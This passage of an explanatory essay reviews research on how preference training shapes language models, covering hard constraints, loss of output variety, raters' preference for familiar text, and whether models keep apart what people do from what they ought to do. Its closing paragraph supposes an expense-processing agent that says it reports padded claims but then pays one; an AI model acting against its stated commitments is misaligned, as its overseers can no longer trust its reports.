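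With β at 1, training on the change example raises "Give it back" from 0.10 to 0.45, a factor of about 4.5, and lowers "Keep it" from 0.90 to 0.55, a factor of about 0.61. The ratio of these factors is about 7.4, and its logarithm is 2, the original reward gap. In experiments on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that their method did at least as well as the usual one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the method makes training much simpler and more stable.

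A trained model's probabilities reflect both how people write and what raters approve of, and the method also helps to separate the two. After training, "Keep it" is still the more likely answer, at 55%, so someone who read that probability as a recommendation would conclude that the chatbot favours keeping the money. If we also have the base model, we can infer that the raters preferred giving the money back, because training made "Keep it" less likely and "Give it back" more likely.

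We get back only the score, so we still have no zero point that separates permitted answers from forbidden ones. The calculation is exact only if training reached its target.

### Ruling answers out

Some rules don't involve trade-offs. A company might require its chatbot never to swear and otherwise leave it free to talk normally. Korbak and colleagues describe this with a function b(y) that is 1 if an answer contains no swearing and 0 if it does. The target is then

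π(y) = π₀(y) × b(y) / Z.

Suppose 50% of a base model's greetings to customers are rude (they contain a swear word), 30% are formal and 20% are friendly. The middle columns of the table show training with a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for any greeting without swearing. The last column shows the hard constraint.

| Greeting | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
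| Rude | 50% | 27% | 12% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Formal | 30% | 44% | 53% | 60% | 60% |
| Friendly | 20% | 29% | 35% | 40% | 40% |

The hard constraint can reduce a greeting's probability to 0, but a KL penalty never quite does, however low β is. In every column the formal greeting is one and a half times as likely as the friendly one, because neither the reward nor the constraint favours one over the other.

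The hard constraint is the probability of a greeting given that it doesn't swear. This matches the probabilistic version of the Anderson–Kanger reduction, with "no swearing" as the condition *d*. The formal greeting's 60% probability therefore doesn't make it more permissible than the friendly one. Deciding what belongs in the condition is easy for a list of swear words but hard for "gives no dishonest advice".

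Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that among all models that never break the rule, this one is the closest to the base model in KL divergence, and that the KL target approaches it as β approaches 0. But he argues that in practice, lowering β to get closer to a hard constraint tends to produce something else.

His reason is that a real language model can't match the target exactly, so training can only find the best available approximation. He gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which are valid. One approximation is valid 93% of the time and keeps the three valid outputs in nearly the right proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives a single output 88% of the probability. The second has an average reward 0.05 higher but a larger KL penalty. His figures imply that the higher reward outweighs the extra penalty once β is below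 about 0.06. So training may remove most of the variety among valid outputs to avoid the last few violations.

Filtering avoids this, because a developer can throw away any answer that breaks the rule and ask the model for another. This takes two attempts on average with the greetings, but would take 10,000 if only one answer in 10,000 complied. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) instead train models to imitate the filtered base model. They tested this on mathematical proofs that a computer can check, where the only proof of a hard theorem may be an unusual one. Given many attempts, some versions of their method were more likely to find at least one correct proof than any alternative they tested.

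Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Kruszewski and colleagues, like Dymetman, blame the way training approximates its target. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target, because at any β, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model. A correct answer that starts out 1,000 times as common as another therefore stays that way. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. More than one of these explanations may be true of the same model. Some developers drop the penalty when they train models on problems with checkable answers, which leaves nothing in the objective to favour variety.

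GX-Chen and colleagues would give rare good answers a higher reward, so that all good answers are equally likely. In the greetings example with β at 1, the friendly greeting would need a bonus of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The resulting equal probabilities are similar to Finlay's equal starting probabilities. Making good answers equally likely makes sense for someone who wants many different proofs, but a rule that permits two greetings doesn't require a chatbot to use them equally often.

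### A preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that raters' verdicts depend on how common an answer is, though the discussion so far has treated the two as independent. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust statements that are easy to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspected that raters favour familiar wording, and they measured familiarity by the probability a base model assigns to the text.

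They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they found that the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted weight on familiarity was 0.57 when they measured familiarity with the base model Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with the base model GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of getting the higher rating.

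Zhang and colleagues then worked out what such a preference would do to a model trained with a KL penalty. They write the reward as

r(y) = true quality of y + α ln π₀(y),

where α is the weight on familiarity. Putting this into the formula for the target gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp([true quality + α ln π₀(y)] / β) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Familiarity now counts twice, once through the KL penalty and again through the raters. Any α above 0 makes the exponent greater than 1, which exaggerates whatever differences the base model already had.

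When answers are equally good, their relative probabilities depend only on their base probabilities raised to this power. In the earlier example, the formal greeting had a probability of 60% and the friendly one 40%. If α and β are both 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the odds rise from 3 to 2 to 9 to 4, and the formal greeting's share rises to 69%. With an exponent of 7, its share would be about 94%. The friendly greeting loses share because it was less common at the start and raters like the familiar, even though nobody judged it worse. The chatbot gradually stops offering the rare option, even without a rule like the threshold rule, which forbade people to play the oboe because few of them do.

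The measured weight of 0.57 can't be used directly to calculate the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the exponent applies to the probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total, so with β at 0.1 the exponent is about 1.06, not 6.7. The effect can still matter. If one of two equally good answers has tokens that are typically 1.5 times as probable as the other's, the raters' preference alone adds 0.57 × ln 1.5, or about 0.23, to its score. At β = 0.1, that multiplies its odds by about ten, on top of the advantage it already had.

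It is also unclear how much of this preference is bias. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may be more predictable. In four other datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answer was also the more familiar one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But they couldn't hold correctness equal in most of those datasets, and in one of them GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers.

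Their remedy changes only the request. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, a user asks for five, with a probability for each. In their tests of creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. When they asked models to name an American state, the answers were mostly a few states such as California and Texas. When they asked for states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. So a model may retain less common options even when it rarely chooses them.

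### Do trained models prefer predictable stories?

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. If training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also make the model favour predictable writing when it judges, and the next model trained on its judgments would become more predictable still. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each with seven billion parameters. They had each family's model write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family at three stages: as a base model, after training on example answers, and after direct preference optimization.

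The writing did become more predictable. The trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the OLMo-2 base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising than the Zephyr base model's. A base model from the other family scored the stories in each comparison.

Training hardly changed how the models judged stories. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the models which of two stories was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one had grown by as much as one percentage point, according to their best estimates. These estimates are imprecise because they used only ten story prompts, and growth of up to about 5 points is possible for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

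This doesn't contradict the study of human raters, because a model could have learned the raters' liking for the familiar from ordinary text before any of this training. The OLMo-2 base model already leaned slightly towards predictable stories. But the timing makes it less clear how much raters' preferences explain. By the other family's measure, almost all the increase in predictability came from training on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training did make the stories still more familiar to each family's own fully trained model, so the timing doesn't settle the question.

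The result also shows that we can't infer what a model will judge better from what it is likely to write. The formula for the target suggests one reason, since a common story can be more probable than a better one if the base model favours it strongly enough. So a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot can recognise that the woman should return the £10 has to ask it to compare the two answers, not just count how often it says "Keep it".

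A model's judgment can depend on how the question is worded. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was more *creative*, the Zephyr model trained on example answers preferred a scrambled copy of a story to the original 87% of the time. It passed the same test when they asked which story was better.

They also tried to separate predictability from quality by using a single model to produce less predictable stories. Making the model's choices more random made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that hasn't existed for centuries, yet the river is also missing from the map. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable story better in six of them. This is weak evidence because there were so few pairs, but it suggests that some of the apparent bias towards familiar text is a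 reasonable preference for coherent stories.

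## Do language models keep what is done apart from what should be done?

What a language model writes depends partly on what is common and partly on what raters liked, but a user can still ask it separately what people do and what they should do. A chatbot might answer that many people would keep £10 of extra change and that they ought to give it back. It would then represent the norm as different from the habit. It could still reason badly with the norm, for instance by denying that a woman who has to return the money is allowed to return it. Even if it reasoned correctly, it could fail to act on the norm, for instance by keeping customers' money after a shop put it in charge of refunds.

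### Predicting what players do

If training on preferences moves a model towards behaviour that people approve of, it might make the model worse at predicting what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

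| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split of some money that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy a product on the word of a seller who profits from every sale | 3,180 | 32 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with somebody else | 1,182 | 25 pairs | 1 pair |
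| Matrix games | Which of two moves to make, over ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 pairs | 13 pairs |

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and everything that had happened so far, then looked at the probabilities of the possible next words. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.2, its prediction was 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or a 75% chance that the person accepted. They then compared the models in each pair by how closely their predictions correlated with people's decisions. Base models did better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

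The researchers left out about half of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs of models across four kinds of game). They dropped a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available answers, or if both models predicted people poorly. These exclusions don't seem to have produced the result, because base models won most of the comparisons at every cut-off the researchers tried. The base models' lead also didn't depend on the chat format that developers use for post-trained models. Base models won by 5 to 1 when both models in a pair received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format.

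Shapira and colleagues think post-training gives models a "normative bias". Suppose Alice offers Bob £20 out of £100, then makes nearly the same offer in each of the next three rounds while the money loses value. Bob would now gain by accepting, but he may well refuse because he resents how she has treated him. People in these bargaining games bluff, retaliate and bear grudges, but raters seldom reward a chatbot for doing so. Training with a KL penalty therefore makes such responses less likely, even if people often choose them.

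### Where post-trained models did better

The post-trained models predicted people better on games that are played only once, so post-training had not simply damaged them, which would have made their predictions worse in every setting. Shapira and colleagues used 2,416 of these games, with about 93,000 human decisions, and the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs of models. It also predicted better in 62 of 90 pairs when people chose between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

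A similar change happened within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, post-trained models won by 61 to 32, but from the second round onwards they lost by 82 to 4. They also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), but those smaller leads could easily be chance.

The researchers' explanation is that people behave more as theory prescribes in simple, unrepeated situations, so a model biased towards the norm predicts their choices better. For games played once, the theory prescribes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with averages of 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'.

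This explanation uses "normative" both for the equilibrium of a game and for behaviour that people approve of. These differ in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the equilibrium, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Shapira and colleagues describe the answers that raters approve of as "cooperative, fair, and socially appropriate". Training on such approval should therefore push a model away from the equilibrium in this game. Yet post-trained models also predicted people better in single games of this type, by 57 pairs to 14.

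The experiments are good evidence that post-training makes models worse at predicting people who have a history with each other, but weaker evidence that a moral norm is the cause. Shapira and colleagues suggest that familiarity with textbook games may contribute, since the training text will have included many simple games and post-training may reinforce the textbook answers. Post-training can also make a model's probabilities less informative. A model that answers 99% both when 60% of people would accept and when 90% would no longer distinguishes the two cases, whatever it has learned about fairness. Less informative probabilities can't be the whole explanation, though, because they would also have hurt the post-trained models on the single games and the lotteries.

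The people in the longer games played against language models, though most of them saw only a name such as "Alice". The predictions all came from models whose weights anyone can download, because companies that sell access to their largest models don't usually release the base versions. Among these models, the base versions' advantage grew with size. In bargaining, the typical gap between the two correlations was 0.22 for models with fewer than three billion parameters and 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more.

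If a chatbot simulating voters or customers does what people are supposed to do, a researcher might therefore conclude that it has reproduced what they actually do. She would notice the difference only where people break the norm.

### Reporting a friend

A model can predict people badly and still recognise that they don't always do what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, a paper from April 2026, tested this by asking six post-trained models separate questions about the same situations. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used models that included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each situation, somebody witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The frauds range from padding a travel claim by $20 to padding a department's budget by $20,000 with fabricated paperwork. The culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative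 of the witness. The model then had to answer one of three questions with "yes" or "no" and give a reason:

- Is it right to report it in that situation?
- Do people report it in that situation?
- Do you report it in that situation?

There were 432 prompts for each question, and the researchers calculated how often each model answered "yes" at each combination of severity and closeness. When the question was whether reporting is right, the median of these rates was above 0.9 in every model. When asked whether people report, the models answered "yes" only about half the time, more often for serious crimes and less often when the culprit was close to the witness. When asked whether they themselves report, they answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on average, so their stated choices followed what they called right rather than what they expected people to do.

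In one case, the witness's best friend is breaking into a house to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him is right, because the crime could hurt others and friendship doesn't outweigh that harm. It also answered that people don't report him, because loyalty may override the impulse to report.

It is consistent to hold that most people wouldn't report a friend and that they ought to. The gap between the models' predictions and their choices is therefore not in itself inconsistent, although the paper treats it as such and warns that advice which ignores how people behave may seem detached. If the models' choices had followed their predictions, the models would have been treating what most people do as what people ought to do.

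The paper also makes the better criticism that the models' norm may be too narrow. Many people think loyalty to family is a duty in itself, a view the paper notes is especially prominent in parts of East and South Asia. A chatbot that told a woman to report her mother over a $20 expense claim would have kept what is common apart from what is right, but it might still be wrong about what is right.

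The figures for what people do are hard to interpret because the models could answer only "yes" or "no". If 40% of witnesses would report a certain theft, an accurate model might reasonably answer "no" every time to "Do people report it?", which would give a score of 0 instead of 0.4. An average of 0.5 therefore means that the models answered "yes" to about half the prompts. It is not an estimate of the share of witnesses who would report. Asking what percentage of witnesses would report the crime would have been more informative.

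It is also unclear whether the predictions were accurate. The researchers found that they correlated strongly with four people's judgements of 80 of the situations. But these people judged whether each case *should* be reported, so their answers can't confirm a prediction about what witnesses do. If anything, the correlation suggests that the models' predictions of behaviour varied with these people's sense of duty.

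The researchers also counted the moral words in the models' explanations and found more words about loyalty when a model was predicting people than when it was judging what was right. The dictionary they used is crude. It counts "betraying" and "company" as words about loyalty, but "betrayal" as a word about fairness. However, a separate program that rates whole passages gave similar results.

Four versions of OLMo, an open model, fit the pattern less well. One answered "yes" more often about what people do (75%) than about what is right (58%). Two others answered "yes" 77% and 84% of the time about what is right, 61% and 53% about themselves, and 13% and 11% about people, so their own choices fell between the norm and the prediction. All four were post-trained, so the comparison can't show how a base model would have answered.

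### Hours spent glubbing

Each question in that study was clearly about either people's behaviour or what is right. Many questions could be about either, and a model's answer may then mix the two, as people's idea of a normal amount did in Bear and Knobe's experiments. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) looked for this mixture in language models. They published a considerably revised version at a conference in 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*.

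Their clearest experiment uses an invented hobby called glubbing. They gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, with a grade from A+ to D− for each person. The mean was about 45 hours. In one version more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours did, and in a third the best grades went to people near the mean. They then asked GPT-4 either to give the average or to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours", and ran each version a hundred times.

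| What earned the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Number that GPT-4 picked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Fewer hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Hours near the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 could evidently work out the average, but the numbers it picked shifted towards the values graded as good, even when it was instructed to avoid this. The shift was much larger downwards (8.5 hours) than upwards (1.8 hours). The midpoint of the two results is 41.6 hours, well below the mean, so GPT-4 may also have had some bias towards low numbers.

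Sivaprasad and colleagues then asked about each of 500 real quantities in three ways. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day". GPT-4's average and ideal differed for 444 of the quantities. In 304 of these (68%), its answer to the third question was on the same side of its average as its ideal, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

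A smaller test in the paper's appendix shows how this way of counting can mislead. It covers 36 quantities that people had judged in an earlier study, and many of GPT-4's numbers make no sense.

| Quantity | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's ideal | Number GPT-4 picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.70 |
| Dollars of tax a person evades | 508 | 0 | 2.88 |
| Times a person checks a phone in a day | 79.35 | 22.24 | 3.60 |
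| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | 3.20 |

GPT-4's number was between 2.5 and 4 for 24 of the 36 quantities, so it seems to have picked a small number whatever the question was about. The ideal is below the average for most of these quantities, since people would like less crime, less waiting and fewer lies, so a small number usually counts as a shift towards the ideal. According to the averages and ideals in the appendix, a program that always answered 3 would have been on the ideal side of the average for 26 of the 36 quantities (72%), compared with 24 for GPT-4.

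The 2025 revision still contains these figures. The plain question in the test of 500 quantities should have produced more sensible numbers, because it asks about the quantity directly. However, when most ideals are low, counting which side of the average an answer falls on can't distinguish a pull towards the ideal from a preference for low numbers. The glubbing experiment is better evidence, because the researchers reversed which direction was good and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

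The faulty numbers also undermine one of the paper's conclusions. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared how far GPT-4 and people moved towards the ideal on the quantities they shared, and found a correlation of −0.02. They concluded that a model's values needn't match people's, which their online summary, also called *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), lists among the three main findings. But the correlation is very weak evidence about values, because the numbers behind it are mostly close to 3.

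GPT-4's stated ideals are more informative. It gave 0 as the ideal for 19 of the 36 quantities, whereas people's average ideal was 0 for only one of their quantities, the number of times a person cheats on a partner. For the share of high-school students who drink underage, people's average ideal was about 14% and GPT-4's was 0. Part of this difference may come from averaging, since a few participants who see no harm in teenage drinking can keep the average above 0.

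The test of 500 quantities also included base models, which lets us compare them with their post-trained versions.

| Model | Base: answers on the ideal side | Post-trained: answers on the ideal side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

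The share of answers on the ideal side rose by 3 to 11 percentage points in all five pairs, which fits Shapira and colleagues' claim that post-training moves models towards a norm. But four of the five base models already gave significantly more answers on the ideal side than chance would predict. Unless this only reflects a tendency to give low numbers, models learn some of their lean towards the ideal from ordinary text. That would not be surprising, because people write a lot about how much sleep or exercise they ought to get.

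Confusing what is done with what should be done could do harm in medicine. The researchers told GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate differed from its own average in the direction of the ideal, which was usually a shorter time. A hospital that used such estimates to plan its beds might expect patients to leave sooner than they will.

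The authors' summary advises developers to treat a model's samples as "opinions with a moral tilt, not neutral draws". In the glubbing experiment, asking for the average would have been a simpler and sufficient precaution, because GPT-4 reported it correctly whenever asked.

### What follows from "must"

A model that states norms correctly may still draw the wrong conclusions from them. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking five models whether a conclusion follows from a given premise. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, were released in 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

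The researchers compared reasoning about obligation with reasoning about certainty because the two have nearly the same logic. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, just as whatever is certain is possible. English also uses "must" for both, as in "you must be quiet" and "she must be an expert". Without worked examples, all five models scored lower on obligation than on certainty. GPT-4o got 84% of the obligation problems and 94% of the certainty problems right, and Llama 3.3 70B got 79% and 92%. After one worked example of each type of inference, GPT-4o's score for obligation rose to 97%, above its 92% for certainty.

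The gap without examples comes partly from how the researchers marked the answers. The obligation problems included three extra types of inference, based on Ross's paradox and free choice permission, for which the answer key follows ordinary intuition, not standard deontic logic. These types account for 160 of the 640 problems, so a program that applied standard deontic logic perfectly would have scored 75%, less than GPT-4o scored without examples.

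The same difficulty affects the most surprising result, that most of the models did poorly on the step from "obligatory" to "permitted". In one problem, GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". The answer key marks this as a mistake, but "can choose to" normally means that an act is optional. In deontic logic an obligatory act is permitted without being optional, so GPT-4o's answer is defensible. Ozeki and colleagues found that the wording of permission often caused these errors. Even allowing for that, the models were inconsistent, since they tended to accept the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

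A clearer failure is that the models' answers depended on whether the statements were sensible. GPT-4o was right about 94% of the obligation problems that agreed with common sense, 87% of those with made-up words, and only 72% of those that contradicted common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". What follows from a rule doesn't depend on whether the rule is a good one. A historian who asks what a cruel law permitted wants to know about that law, and a model that lets its own view of right and wrong affect the answer is no use to her. People make similar mistakes. (The paper reports Phi-4, a smaller model, as an exception that did best on the statements that contradict common sense. But its percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems only if two of them have changed places, in which case it behaved like the others.)

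People often reason better about social rules than about other subjects. The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people don't realise that they have to turn over the A and the 7 to check this. But if the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over 18, most people realise that they need to check a beer drinker's age and what a 16-year-old is drinking.

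The models showed no such advantage overall. On problems with two premises and no worked examples, GPT-4o scored 78% with obligation and 63% with certainty. Phi-4 did about equally well on both, and the smallest Llama model scored close to chance on both. But GPT-4o did worse with obligation on the single-premise problems, so it is hard to say whether norms are easier or harder for these models.

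Negation caused more trouble. Suppose Mia must submit assignments if she is a first-year student, but she isn't one. It doesn't follow that she needn't submit them, because another rule may require the same of second-year students. GPT-4o was especially weak on inferences of this form. A chatbot that made this mistake could tell people they had no duty merely because one rule didn't apply to them.

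### Saying and doing

None of these experiments shows whether a model acts on a norm. A chatbot that answers "yes" to "Do you report it?" is responding to a hypothetical crime and has nobody to report it to.

Shapira and colleagues' games come closer to testing behaviour. Their standard prompt put the model in the role of the player, so its probability for "accept" served as a prediction of the player's decision, but it would also have been the model's own chance of accepting if it had been playing. The post-trained models might have lost to the base models because they were giving their own choices instead of predicting the player's. To check this in bargaining and negotiation, the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do, and base models still won by 105 to 3. When the prompt described the model as an outside observer, base models won by 92 to 5. Telling the models to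 be selfish also made little difference.

So post-trained models may give different answers when asked what people do and what the models themselves would do, yet fail to use that difference when predicting a particular person's next decision. The two studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has shown both results in the same model. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a chatbot that can explain why people stay loyal to their friends can also predict when a given person will.

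A developer could test whether a model acts on a norm by having an agent process expense claims, including one that its user's brother has padded by $20. She could then count how often the agent reports the padded claim when nobody has mentioned right and wrong. Suppose the agent had earlier said that it reports such claims, but then paid this one. As with Anscombe's two lists, the mistake would be in the statement if it was a forecast, but in the payment if the statement was a commitment.
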